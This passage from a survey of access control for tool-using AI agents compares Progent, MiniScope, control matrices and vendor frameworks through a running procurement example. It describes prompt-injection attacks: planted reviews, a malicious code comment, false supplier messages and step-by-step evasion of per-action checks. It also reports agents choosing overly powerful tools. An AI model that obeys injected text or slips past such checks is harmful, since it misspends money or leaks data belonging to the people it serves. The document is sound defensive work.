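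Conseca completed two fewer tasks than an unrestricted agent, and about as many as an agent under a simple ban on deletion. Some tasks failed because Conseca blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary. The security result is weaker evidence because it rests on a single planted message, which isn't enough to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

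*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that an attacker could get past Conseca by manipulating the agent that plans the task. That agent could predict which rules Conseca would write, then choose steps that each pass but together cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian had acknowledged that their rules check one action at a time, and proposed rules for sequences of actions as future work.

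*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that also sets limits early. It limits an agent's authority to what the task is predicted to need, and it does this before any text from the code repository is available. A malicious comment in the code therefore cannot raise the limit, and sub-agents can receive authority only within it.

Access rules written in advance work badly if the user's request refers to something the agent hasn't read yet. If Dana asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in her manager's latest email, a policy written before anyone opens the email has to be either too narrow to be useful or broad enough to allow almost anything.

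### Rules that change during the task

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present, lets the rules change as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool, with conditions on the values in the call. Dana's grant might become:

```
allow place_order if supplier in [Alder, Birch] and total <= 800
```

Progent blocks any tool call that no rule covers, and its rules that forbid a call take priority over those that allow it. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the result might justify changing the rules. If so, it reads the result and proposes new rules.

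The model may have just read an attacker's text, so Progent checks its proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for a tool call that the new rules would allow but the old ones would block. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a change automatically if it only narrows the rules, and any other change needs approval. Suppose the assistant learns that Alder, one of the two suppliers on its list, has no toner. Progent can remove Alder automatically. Replacing Alder with Cedar needs approval because the assistant couldn't order from Cedar before, even though the list would still have two names. The replacement would need approval even if the limit were lowered to 500 euros at the same time.

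Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, while ASB (Agent Security Bench) has ten other scenarios. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, attacks succeeded as follows:

| Benchmark | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. They also compared Progent with six existing defences on AgentDojo. One of these, which removes whole tools before the task begins, stopped fewer attacks than Progent and prevented more useful work, because it couldn't allow a payment tool for one recipient and block it for another.

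In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the rules, so the solver didn't block anything. The low attack rates therefore come mainly from the language model writing good rules rather than from the solver. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules reduced successful attacks to 2.5% without any later updates.

Refusing every expansion reduced the attack success rate to slightly below the 1.0% achieved with automatic approval. Human review reduced it to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer knew to reject malicious recipients. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which suggests that users would see few approval requests, at least when the policy allows harmless read-only tools from the start, as it did on AgentDojo.

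The benefit also depends on the agent's model. Without added defence, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%. The proportional reduction is similar to that for most attacks on GPT-4o, but it prevents far fewer attacks in absolute terms.

Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the rules. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. In Dana's case, a planted review could persuade the assistant to buy overpriced toner from Birch, and Progent would allow the order if it cost less than 800 euros. Zhou and Zhang point out that checks of this kind also depend on knowing what each tool really does.

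### The least authority for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of permissions that an agent's plan requires. It starts from OAuth scopes, the named permissions that services such as Gmail already use, and treats a scope that covers more tools as broader and more sensitive.

Suppose the assistant plans to read a delivery email and add the date to Dana's calendar. Permission to read mail covers two tools, full mail access covers ten, and permission to edit the calendar covers three. If the cost of a scope is the number of tools it covers, reading mail and editing the calendar cost 2 + 3 = 5, while full mail access and editing the calendar cost 10 + 3 = 13. MiniScope solves larger versions of this problem with integer linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices. In simplified form:

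minimise Σ cₛxₛ, so that at least one chosen scope covers every tool in the plan

Here cₛ is the cost of scope s, and xₛ is 1 if MiniScope chooses that scope and 0 otherwise. MiniScope then asks the user for any permission she hasn't already given. It blocks calls outside her permissions and keeps her credentials away from the agent. Its security definition requires every executed call to fall within what the user has permitted, even if an attacker controls both the language model and the data in the connected services.

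Zhu and colleagues evaluated MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the smallest set of permissions. Proprietary models found it 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope added about 1–6% to the running time. Using its method, they also found six real connectors (links between AI assistants and services) with more access than they needed.

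In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, answering these requests might take Dana more effort than reading her own email. The evaluation focuses on permissions, delay and user effort, so it has no attack rate to compare with Progent's. MiniScope also can't stop misuse within a granted scope, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

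*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set of permissions is unique. For example, an agent might learn a delivery date from either Dana's mailbox or the department's shared calendar. Neither permission includes the other, so the system chooses between them based on the weight assigned to each, and somebody has to decide whether Dana's email is more sensitive than her colleagues' appointments.

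The plan itself may also be more intrusive than necessary. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes records locally with one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. Each permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, even though the task doesn't require any of them. They therefore propose choosing a plan π that meets the required quality and satisfies:

A(π) ⊆ G

A(π) is the authority the plan needs, and G is what the current grant allows. If the assistant can compare quotations well enough itself, it should do that before asking to upload the company's invoices to a comparison service.

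Without prompting, agents don't reliably avoid tools that are more powerful than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. It argues that planners should consider the privileges a plan needs before choosing it, because a check at execution comes too late to produce a better plan.

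### When the judge is unsure

Some requests don't fit any existing rule. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, propose that a language model should judge them and estimate its own uncertainty. (TBAC is task-based access control, which grants permissions for the duration of a task.) The judge writes a policy for the new task, and the system sends it to a human security officer if:

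R > 8.0 or v > 0.6

R is the highest risk score, out of 10, of any tool in the policy, and v is the uncertainty, from 0 to 1. A company can change both thresholds. To estimate v, it could ask the same model for a policy several times, or ask several models, and measure how much the answers differ.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database, change a firewall and restore a backup. The firewall tool has a risk score of 9.5 and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75, so a person reviews the request. In another example, an agent counts new sales leads and posts the total to Slack. The risk score is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the agent can proceed.

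Fleming and colleagues made up these scores to illustrate the method. They report no experiment, so there is no baseline and no evidence about attacks or completed tasks. The design's most doubtful assumption is that a model will give varied answers when it is wrong. If a planted sentence fools the judge the same way all ten times, the wrong answers will agree and v will be low. Fleming and colleagues leave calibrating uncertainty and defending against this kind of attack to future work.

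The risk score, R, is easier to protect. It is the highest score among the tools in the proposed policy, so ordinary code could calculate it without a language model. An attacker who fooled the judge could then lower the uncertainty but not the risk score. If changing a supplier's bank details scored 9, a person would always review it.

The results for these systems don't support a ranking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. It recommends measuring the share of attacks prevented, along with wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of audit records. Progent has the strongest evidence on preventing attacks, while MiniScope has more evidence on delay and how often users must confirm actions.

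### When safety evidence no longer applies

A company usually gives an agent authority because it has some evidence that the agent is safe. Suppose the procurement assistant is allowed to place orders without review because it resisted prompt injections in a test. If the vendor then replaces the model, the test report is still genuine, but it describes the assistant with the old model.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes making authority depend on whether such evidence still applies. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if:

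Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence supports claims, such as "the assistant resists instructions hidden in quotations", and the company's policy determines how much authority each claim justifies. If the new model leaves that claim without support, the policy might limit unreviewed orders to 200 euros:

min(5,000; 2,000; 800; 200) = 200 euros

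When the new model passes the test, the assistant can get its 800-euro limit back, but better evidence can't raise the limit above what Dana has granted.

An agent's authority can also shrink when the agent itself hasn't changed. Shajari describes a trading agent that was safe in tests under certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. After a severe disruption, those tests no longer apply, so the system might lower the agent's limits, require human approval or restrict it to making recommendations.

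An agent's limit may fall while one of its orders is waiting in a queue. Shajari's system gives each state of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch, and attaches that number to every approval. If an order is approved in epoch 41 and the agent's limit falls before the order goes out, the current epoch becomes 42 and the enforcement point rejects the order. The agent can apply again under the new limit. If a reassessment leaves the agent's authority unchanged, the epoch stays the same and waiting orders are unaffected.

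A gap can remain between the final check and the trade. To close it, the receiving system must check the epoch and carry out the order in one step, which an outside broker may not offer.

Shajari acknowledges that continuous authorization is an old idea. Usage control, an earlier access-control model, already allowed a system to reconsider permission while someone was using a resource. Shajari's proposal adds an explicit link between authority and the evidence that justifies it. Shajari tested the software in a simulated trading system, where it rejected outdated orders and reduced and restored authority as intended. The tests cover one domain and don't show that the method prevents harm in practice.

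The method also depends on somebody listing the conditions under which each test result holds. If the assistant's test used only English quotations and nobody recorded that, a quotation in Polish won't trigger a reassessment.

### Evidence and authority

Context can help an agent choose among actions that its grant already permits, but it must not enlarge the grant. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with an agent that may send a report to a partner organisation's designated contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, so the agent can send her the report. The agent also retrieves a document containing a request to send Bob a copy. The agent can understand the request, but the document has no authority to add a recipient.

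The names "Alice" and "Bob" are both new to the agent. The user had already authorised a message to the contact and accepted the directory as the way to identify that person, but nobody with authority had agreed to a second recipient.

A source's answer can cause harm even when a system restricts its form. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". This leaves no room for hidden instructions, but a false "yes" could still release confidential data, so the system has to check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

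A user can also authorise some flexibility in advance. Dana might let the assistant buy any stationery on the facilities manager's weekly list that costs less than 100 euros. If the manager adds envelopes on Tuesday, the assistant can order them without asking Dana, but it can't order a laptop he adds. In Progent, a list that required a new tool would normally trigger a request for approval, but a company could configure the system to approve trusted cases in advance.

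Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a ceiling for the agent's role, a classifier that can select permissions based on the task's context, and a list of forbidden combinations. The ceiling limits the damage if the classifier misclassifies the task.

This distinction protects Dana only if her grant is specific. If she tells the assistant to do whatever Birch's email asks, an instruction in the email to change a bank account arguably falls within her grant, and the company's own policy would have to forbid the change. The company also needs to guard the directory as carefully as the supplier register.

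Letting untrusted text narrow a grant is safer, but it can still cause harm. Suppose an attacker plants a message saying that Birch has closed. Progent could remove Birch from the permitted suppliers without approval, since this only narrows the rules. The assistant might then buy from Alder at a higher price, so the attacker would have steered the purchase even though the assistant's authority had shrunk.

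### How a correct rule gets lost

A company can write the right rule and still fail to enforce it. In the email example from the discussion of tokens, the user approved sending one summary to Alice, but the credential granted only the general permission "may send mail". Checking the credential's signature more carefully wouldn't help, because the credential never included the limit to that one email.

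Dana's instructions could lose their detail in a similar way. Suppose she asks for toner from Birch, costing no more than 800 euros and delivered to the print room.

| Stage | Limits that remain |
|---|---|
| Dana's request | Toner, Birch, 800 euros, print room |
| Written policy | Birch, 800 euros |
| Credential | May place orders |
| Purchasing system, if it checks only the credential | Any order |

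The first loss is a mistake in expressing what Dana wants, and she could catch it by reading the policy. The second happens after the policy is complete, so approving the policy can't prevent it. Zhou and Zhang treat these as separate problems and recommend recording the exact version the user approved, so that later checks enforce the same limits.

They state a condition for preserving the policy after approval. Every effect that the system allows must be one that the approved policy permits:

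α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those credentials and rules allow. α translates those effects into the policy's terms, for example by turning a technical request to a mail server into "send the summary to Bob". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits.

In the email example, ⟦P⟧ contains only "send the summary to Alice". The credential also allows "send the summary to Bob", so the system fails the condition even if the agent never writes to him. Testing only the agent's behaviour could miss this failure. A system that blocked all email would satisfy the condition but stop the agent from doing its job.

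Existing credentials often can't specify permissions in enough detail. *OAuthHub* (2026) examines apps that connect to Google accounts and finds that Google's scopes appear too coarse for their needs, so the apps have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. If an agent does the filtering, an attacker can use prompt injection to tell it to stop.

A company can add the missing limits to the credential if the receiving service will check them. It can also enforce the limits before the request reaches the service. The purchasing system in Dana's company can use the grant's identifier to look up the supplier and the budget. For an outside mail service, the company could route requests through a gateway that accepts only the approved summary and Alice's address.

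The gateway also has to send exactly what it checked. Silverlock points out that DPoP, an OAuth extension that ties a token to a cryptographic key, requires each request to include proof that the sender holds the key. This proof covers the request's type and web address but not its body, which may contain the recipient or amount. Silverlock therefore recommends finalizing the complete request before the check and sending it unchanged.

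Software can sometimes verify Zhou and Zhang's condition automatically. The policy and the tool descriptions must be written in a sufficiently simple formal language, and the translation α must include every possible effect. The agent must also be unable to bypass the controls. These requirements are realistic for a purchasing system with a few well-defined operations, but much harder to meet for an agent that can run arbitrary code.

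Tool descriptions are a particular weakness. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources a tool can access, the data it can send, the possible recipients and the changes it can make. A tool for comparing quotations might begin forwarding them to an outside service without changing its name or inputs. If its contract were out of date, the assistant could disclose prices that Dana never agreed to share, and every check would still pass.

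## How are agent type, delegation and risk combined into one set of controls?

An accurate description of the ordering tool shows what an order can do, but the company still has to decide whether Dana must approve it first. A company can make such decisions in advance with a control matrix, a table of the safeguards required for each combination of agent type, delegation model and risk class. The matrix below is an example for Dana's company. Its figures don't come from any standard, and another company could reasonably choose quite different ones.

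### Building the matrix

The company first lists the risk classes of actions as rows. Here, a low-risk action only reads ordinary business data. A medium-risk action makes a reversible change, such as placing an order that the supplier will cancel on request. A high-risk action is hard to undo, or it involves sensitive data or records that other departments rely on.

The delegation models come next, in columns ordered from strongest to weakest. "On behalf of a user" comes first because the purchasing system can identify both the user and the agent and look up a current grant. Authority from another agent still traces back to Dana's grant, but a misunderstanding may have arisen along the chain. An agent acting in its own right is not acting on a user's request. Impersonation is weakest because it hides the agent.

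Each agent type has a limit on what it may do, and that limit applies in every cell of the table. Knowledge assistants may only read. Transaction agents may read quotations and place orders of up to 2,000 euros, but may never edit the supplier register.

The company can then fill in the cells:

| Risk class | On behalf of a user | From another agent | In its own right | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
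| Low | 60-minute token; any reading tool; basic log | 30-minute token; any reading tool; full log | 30-minute token; any reading tool; full log | 5-minute token; one named file; full log |
| Medium | 10-minute token; orders from registered suppliers up to 1,000 euros; full log | 5-minute token; the same orders up to 500 euros; full log | 5-minute token; the same orders up to 300 euros; full log | Refuse |
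| High | One-use token; one named order up to 1,000 euros; full log; one person approves | One-use token; one named order up to 500 euros; full log; two people approve | Refuse | Refuse |

A basic log records who did what and when. A full log adds the complete request, the chain of delegation and the rule that determined the outcome.

The purchasing system can't detect impersonation, so the authorization server has to enforce the impersonation column by giving agents only short-lived, read-only tokens in Dana's name. These token limits won't stop an agent that clicks through a website where Dana has already signed in.

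### Five requests

Suppose the procurement assistant and one of its sub-agents make these requests in one week. Dana's grant is still 800 euros, and the monthly toner order comes out of the print room's budget.

| Request | Row and column | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Order toner for 300 euros on Dana's behalf; the supplier accepts cancellations | Medium, on behalf of a user | Allow |
| Order letterhead for 250 euros on Dana's behalf; the printer won't take it back | High, on behalf of a user | Ask Dana to approve |
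| Place the monthly toner order, now 340 euros, at 2 a.m. with nobody present | Medium, in its own right | Refuse, because the cap is 300 euros |
| Paper buyer, a sub-agent, orders printed envelopes for 200 euros; the printer won't take them back | High, from another agent | Ask Dana and the facilities manager to approve |
| Change a supplier's bank account on Dana's behalf | High, on behalf of a user | Refuse, because transaction agents may not edit the register |

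The toner order needs no approval because it falls within every limit. The cell allows 1,000 euros, but the cell is only one more limit in the calculation of effective authority:

min(5,000; 2,000; 800; 1,000) = 800 euros

The monthly order fails because it is 40 euros over its cap. If the facilities manager delegates the order to the assistant, the request moves into the first column, where the cap is 1,000 euros, and the order can go through. Unattended requests may be rare anyway. Zheng and colleagues, who developed ExxonMobil's scheme for limiting autonomy, expect most real applications to stay at levels where a person carries out, directs or supervises the work.

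When the paper buyer requests envelopes, Dana's grant has 800 − 300 − 250 = 250 euros left. A 200-euro order can go ahead once both people approve it. The purchasing system would reject a 280-euro order even if both people approved it, because approval in this matrix is an additional requirement and never raises a limit. Dana would have to increase the grant first.

The bank account request fails because the cell covers only orders and the ceiling keeps transaction agents from editing the supplier register. Either reason would be enough today, but the ceiling becomes essential if the company later widens the cell, for example to let another type of agent edit the register with one person's approval. Without ceilings, the procurement assistant could then do the same with only Dana's approval, and redirect payments from every department that buys from that supplier. With the ceiling, an employee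 still has to make the change through the finance department's procedure.

### One cell as a rule

Software can't enforce a cell that says "one person approves" until somebody specifies who that person is and what the approval covers. The cell for high-risk orders on a user's behalf might become:

```
{
  "if": {
    "risk_class": "high",
    "delegation": "on_behalf_of_user"
  },
  "require": {
    "approvals": 1,
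    "approver": "grant.giver",
    "approval_covers": "order.digest",
    "approval_minutes": 60,
    "token_uses": 1,
    "token_minutes": 5,
    "tool": "place_order",
    "max_order_eur": 1000,
    "log": "full"
  },
  "otherwise": "refuse"
}
```

The `order.digest` entry is a fingerprint of the finished order. If the assistant changes the quantity or delivery address after Dana approves, the fingerprint changes and the system must get her approval again. The authorization server issues the token only after she approves, so its five-minute lifetime doesn't run out while the approval is pending. Her 800-euro limit doesn't appear here because it is part of the grant, which the system looks up separately.

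### Eighty-four cells

The illustration has only twelve cells because agent type sits outside the table. With the seven agent types that Liu and colleagues distinguish, a company that wrote separate controls for every combination would need:

7 types × 4 delegation models × 3 risk classes = 84 cells

If each cell sets a token lifetime, a list of tools, a spending cap, a level of logging and a number of approvers, there are 420 settings. Few people could explain why a coding assistant with authority from another agent gets a seven-minute token for a medium-risk action when a decision support system gets a nine-minute one. Treating type as a ceiling reduces the work to 12 cells and 7 ceilings. But a ceiling applies to a type at every level of delegation and risk, so a company that wants a person standing beside every robot that makes a medium-risk movement has to write this as an exception.

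A further rule makes the twelve cells easier to fill and check: higher risk or weaker delegation may add controls but never remove them. If C(r, d) is the set of controls for risk class r and delegation model d, and larger values mean higher risk or weaker delegation, then:

if r ≤ r′ and d ≤ d′, then C(r, d) ⊆ C(r′, d′)

For numeric settings, this means that token lifetimes and spending caps must not rise, and the number of approvers must not fall, as one moves down or to the right. A refusal also applies to everything further down or to the right. For example, if the company refuses medium-risk impersonation, high-risk impersonation is refused automatically.

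Even if each cell only permits or refuses, the rule reduces the possible patterns for twelve cells from 2^12 = 4,096 to 35. A short program can also check the table after every edit by comparing each cell with its neighbours, which takes 17 comparisons. If an administrator raises the cap for sub-agents to 1,500 euros and forgets that agents working directly for a user have only 1,000, the program detects the mistake.

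The rule depends on the order of the columns, which is debatable. An agent acting in its own right has one registered owner, whereas a sub-agent at the end of a long chain may have five people behind it who each assume that another is watching it. A company that can't decide which of these two columns should come first can leave them unordered and compare each only with the first and last columns.

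### What happens to unclassified requests?

New tools can be added before anyone has rated them, so the matrix needs a rule for missing information. Suppose a software update gives the assistant an "update payee" tool that nobody has classified. If the policy treats unrated actions as low risk, the assistant can use the tool without approval, as if it only read data, until somebody notices. A strict default treats an unrated action as high risk. It also refuses any request whose agent type or delegation model is unknown, because the system would have no ceiling or column to apply.

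The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that organisations deny an action by default when the human supervisors are unreachable or when an agent tries something for which no approval policy exists. In the matrix, a high-risk order at midnight would therefore wait or fail.

The strict default causes problems mostly at the beginning. If 40 of the company's 100 tools have no rating, the default treats them as high risk, and the assistant can't use them even for harmless lookups because the high-risk cells allow only orders. An impatient administrator might then mark all 40 as low risk in one afternoon, which would be worse than leaving them unrated. It makes more sense to rate the most-used tools before turning the default on.

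### AWS's four scopes

Published schemes organize controls by different factors. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (November 2025) sorts whole systems into four scopes and lists controls for each under six headings: identity, data and memory, logging, controls on the agent and its model, limits on what it may do, and orchestration.

| Scope | What the calendar agent does | Some of the controls |
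|---|---|---|
| 1, no agency | Finds free times, and a person books the meeting | Read-only permissions, fixed workflow |
| 2, prescribed agency | Proposes a time and sends invitations once a person approves | Signed approvals that expire |
| 3, supervised agency | Books the meeting when a person asks, without further approval | Authentication of the agent, delegated identity, isolated tools |
| 4, full agency | Reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a slot unprompted | Continuous identity checks, anomaly detection, automatic containment |

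The procurement assistant is in Scope 3 when Dana asks it to buy toner. The monthly order starts without her, so it belongs in Scope 4. The scopes don't measure how much harm an action could do, so this 340-euro order would need stricter controls than a 2,000-euro order that an employee had requested. The scopes aren't based on delegation either, though it appears among the controls. AWS lists authentication of the agent itself only from Scope 3 upwards, so a company with a spending cap for agents would have to apply that control from Scope 2.

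AWS distinguishes agency, which is what a system is permitted to do, from autonomy, which is how far it acts without human intervention. It notes that an agent may have a lot of one and little of the other, but in its matrix the two always rise together, from no agency or autonomy in Scope 1 to full agency and autonomy in Scope 4.

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a blog post for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) objects that this merges permission to write with autonomy. One example is an agent that searches millions of payments a day for signs of fraud. It can't block a payment, which suggests Scope 1, but it starts its own investigations, which suggests Scope 4. The controls for Scope 1 would miss the agent's main danger, a large leak of customer records. Huang would limit the agent to 100,000 queries an hour and raise an alarm if one session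 touches more than 50,000 customers' records.

The objection is sound, and the proposed remedy is a grid of nine cells. One axis has read-only, write-only and read-and-write agents, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The other has low, medium and high autonomy, also worth 1 to 3, and Huang multiplies the two numbers:

- fraud agent: 1 × 3 = 3
- agent that writes only with approval: 2 × 1 = 2

Huang describes the fraud agent as the less risky of the two, but the formula gives it the higher score and puts it in a band that needs a more mature security programme. The formula also scores all reading the same, whether an agent reads the canteen menu or the payroll, so a company has to consider the sensitivity of the data separately.

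Another of Huang's examples fits poorly with any rule that only adds controls as risk rises. A security agent isolates infected machines and suspends accounts without approval, because an attacker could succeed while the agent waited. In place of approval, Huang uses a second agent that checks each decision and a hardware switch that lets security managers stop the system. A company with such an agent needs an explicit exception to the rule, which someone senior should have to sign.

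### GovTech's list of capabilities

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework from Singapore's government technology agency, which starts from what an agent can do. It shares the abbreviation ARC with the TrustX framework. A capability is a kind of action, such as running code, searching the internet or making business transactions. Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to lists of tools because many tools do the same job and a single tool can do many different jobs. For example, one connector for the code-hosting service GitHub can read proposed changes and commit new code.

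Each capability brings a set of risks from a central register, along with risks from the agent's components and the system's design. The developer rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drops those below a threshold the organisation has chosen. The remaining risks have controls at three levels: those the organisation must adopt, those it should adopt or adapt, and those recommended for high-risk systems.

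Khoo and colleagues work through the example of a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports. They start with 38 possible risks. Applying thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood leaves 10 risks, which lead to 17 controls. For example, the risk of prompt injection from a malicious website scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. Its controls are to filter for injected instructions, remove special characters from web content, and use a search service that returns structured results instead of raw pages.

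For a hypothetical agent that builds web apps, 25 of the 48 initial risks remain after filtering. Part of the increase over the other agent comes from a lower likelihood threshold of 3, so the two agents' totals don't show how much riskier the web app agent is.

Dana's assistant would have the capabilities for business transactions and internet access, among others. This method would give its developer a more specific list of safeguards than the label "transaction agent" could. But the thresholds need care because they can exclude a severe risk that is unlikely. Suppose the company rates a fraudulent change to the supplier register at 5 for impact but only 2 for likelihood. The research agent's thresholds would exclude that risk. The illustrative matrix would keep the same action in the high-risk row because its rows reflect only possible harm.

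The framework treats roles and access controls as part of a system's design. It doesn't sort requests by whose authority the agent is using, so a company would still need delegation rules to distinguish Dana's order from the monthly one.

### Singapore's model framework

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, updated on 5 June 2026, treats action-space and autonomy as separate axes, while AWS combines them. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do. IMDA's illustration can include a software agent that may read any file without asking but can't change one, the kind of agent that Huang couldn't place in AWS's scopes.

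The framework then splits risk into impact and likelihood. Sensitive data and irreversible actions increase the impact, while autonomy and complicated tasks increase the likelihood of error. Access to outside systems increases both, because the agent can leak data to those systems and pick up malicious instructions from them.

IMDA pays more attention to delegation than AWS or GovTech does. It asks organisations to give every agent its own identity, tie that identity to a supervising agent, a user or a department, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and authority generally shouldn't be transferable. On a strict reading, the procurement assistant couldn't pass part of Dana's grant to the paper buyer, and each sub-agent would need a new authorisation.

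The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones and unusual behaviour, and it lets users add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount. It lists payments as an example of irreversible actions. Read literally, this would require Dana to approve every purchase, even a box of paper. But elsewhere the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the organisation chooses the threshold.

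Several companies contributed case studies, and they show how such advice turns into cells. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, sorts its own IT tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent proposes, the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
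| 2 | 30% | Faulty connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the fault, and an engineer approves the repair |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | The agent does nothing |

Dayos describes every action in tier 1 as reversible. This is doubtful for access requests, because withdrawing access doesn't make a person forget what they have read. The boundary between tiers 1 and 3 is also unclear, because granting an access request changes somebody's permissions, and permission modifications belong in tier 3. The person who confirms a tier 1 action is the one who asked for it, so a mistake could give somebody access to a confidential folder without an engineer seeing the request.

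Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, is a useful test of the rule that risk may only add controls. By default, it can read files freely. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can last for the whole project. A shell command can edit files, delete them and do much else, so the more dangerous action can have the longer approval. To compensate, Tencent requires new approval when an allowed command looks suspicious. This is sensible, but it depends on the software recognising the danger.

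The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents that come with other firms' software to the vendor's own product unless it approves otherwise. A sales platform's agent, for instance, couldn't access MSD's other systems without that approval, even if the systems were connected.

### NIST's planned overlays

NIST is approaching the problem through overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls for information systems. An overlay is a ready-made selection of controls for a particular situation. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines it as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance, made by adapting a standard baseline.

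The project proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Dana's company would therefore move from one list of controls to another once the assistant starts appointing sub-agents to buy toner and paper. The illustrative matrix is divided differently, since a sub-agent changes which column applies but the system as a whole has no category.

Neither agent overlay is available yet. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025. The only draft on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, is a January 2026 annotated outline for predictive AI. The page's most recent update, in October 2026, changed the project's name.

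### Conditional access in Microsoft Entra

Companies can already buy software that applies some of these distinctions. Microsoft Entra is a service that manages identities and issues access tokens, and its Conditional Access feature checks a company's rules before issuing one. Microsoft documents three ways in which an agent can obtain a token, and each determines whose policy applies:

| How the agent works | Identity that receives the token | Whom the policy must target |
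|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | The user, with the agent named as the caller | Users and groups |
| In its own right | The agent | Agent identities |
| Through a user account of its own, with a mailbox and calendar | The agent's user account | Agents' user accounts |

Two of Microsoft's patterns correspond to columns of the illustrative matrix, and another sets up an agent much like an employee. The list has no separate pattern for authority received from another agent.

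Companies can use blueprints to control access by agent type. Every agent identity derives from a blueprint that defines its configuration, and a policy for the blueprint covers all agents derived from it, including those the company creates later. An administrator could make one blueprint for purchasing agents and block all other agents from the purchasing system. Companies can also label agents and resources with custom attributes and write rules based on those labels.

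Microsoft gives instructions for a strict default policy that blocks all agent identities except approved ones. It advises running the policy in "report-only" mode first, so the administrator can see which agents it would block. Dana's company could then find the forgotten agent that pays the water bill before the policy blocks it.

The rows of the matrix rate the risk of an action, but a template from Microsoft uses a risk rating for the agent itself. It blocks any agent that a companion service, Entra ID Protection, detects as high risk, to stop agents that an attacker may have compromised. An uncompromised procurement assistant would pass this check even if it asked to change a bank account, while a compromised one could lose access even to the price list.

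Access policies can leave gaps between the three patterns. A policy that blocks unapproved agent identities doesn't cover an agent working on Dana's behalf, because her own policies apply to that request. Neither a policy for all users nor a policy for a blueprint covers agents' user accounts. A single rule called "block risky agents" would cover only one of the three patterns, though the administrator who wrote it might believe it covered them all. Conditional Access also has no effect on agents that use API keys, because they don't request tokens from Entra.

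Entra makes most of its checks when it issues or renews a token, though some services can respond to certain events almost immediately. Each token is for one resource, such as the purchasing system. Entra can therefore allow or block the assistant's access to that system, but it would not distinguish the toner order from the letterhead order. The purchasing system still has to check the amount, the supplier and whether Dana can cancel the order.

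### Proposed, deployed and tested

These schemes differ widely in how far anyone has tried them.

| Scheme | What determines the controls | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Agency and autonomy on one scale | Published guidance, based on work with customers |
| Huang | Read or write permission, and autonomy | Proposal with worked examples |
| Khoo and colleagues | Capabilities, and the impact and likelihood of each risk | Proposal with two hypothetical examples |
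| IMDA | Action-space, autonomy, impact and likelihood | Government guidance with company case studies |
| NIST | Type of system, such as single or multiple agents | Planned, with no agent overlay yet |
| Microsoft | Whose identity receives the token, the agent's blueprint or labels, and signs of compromise | Product on sale |

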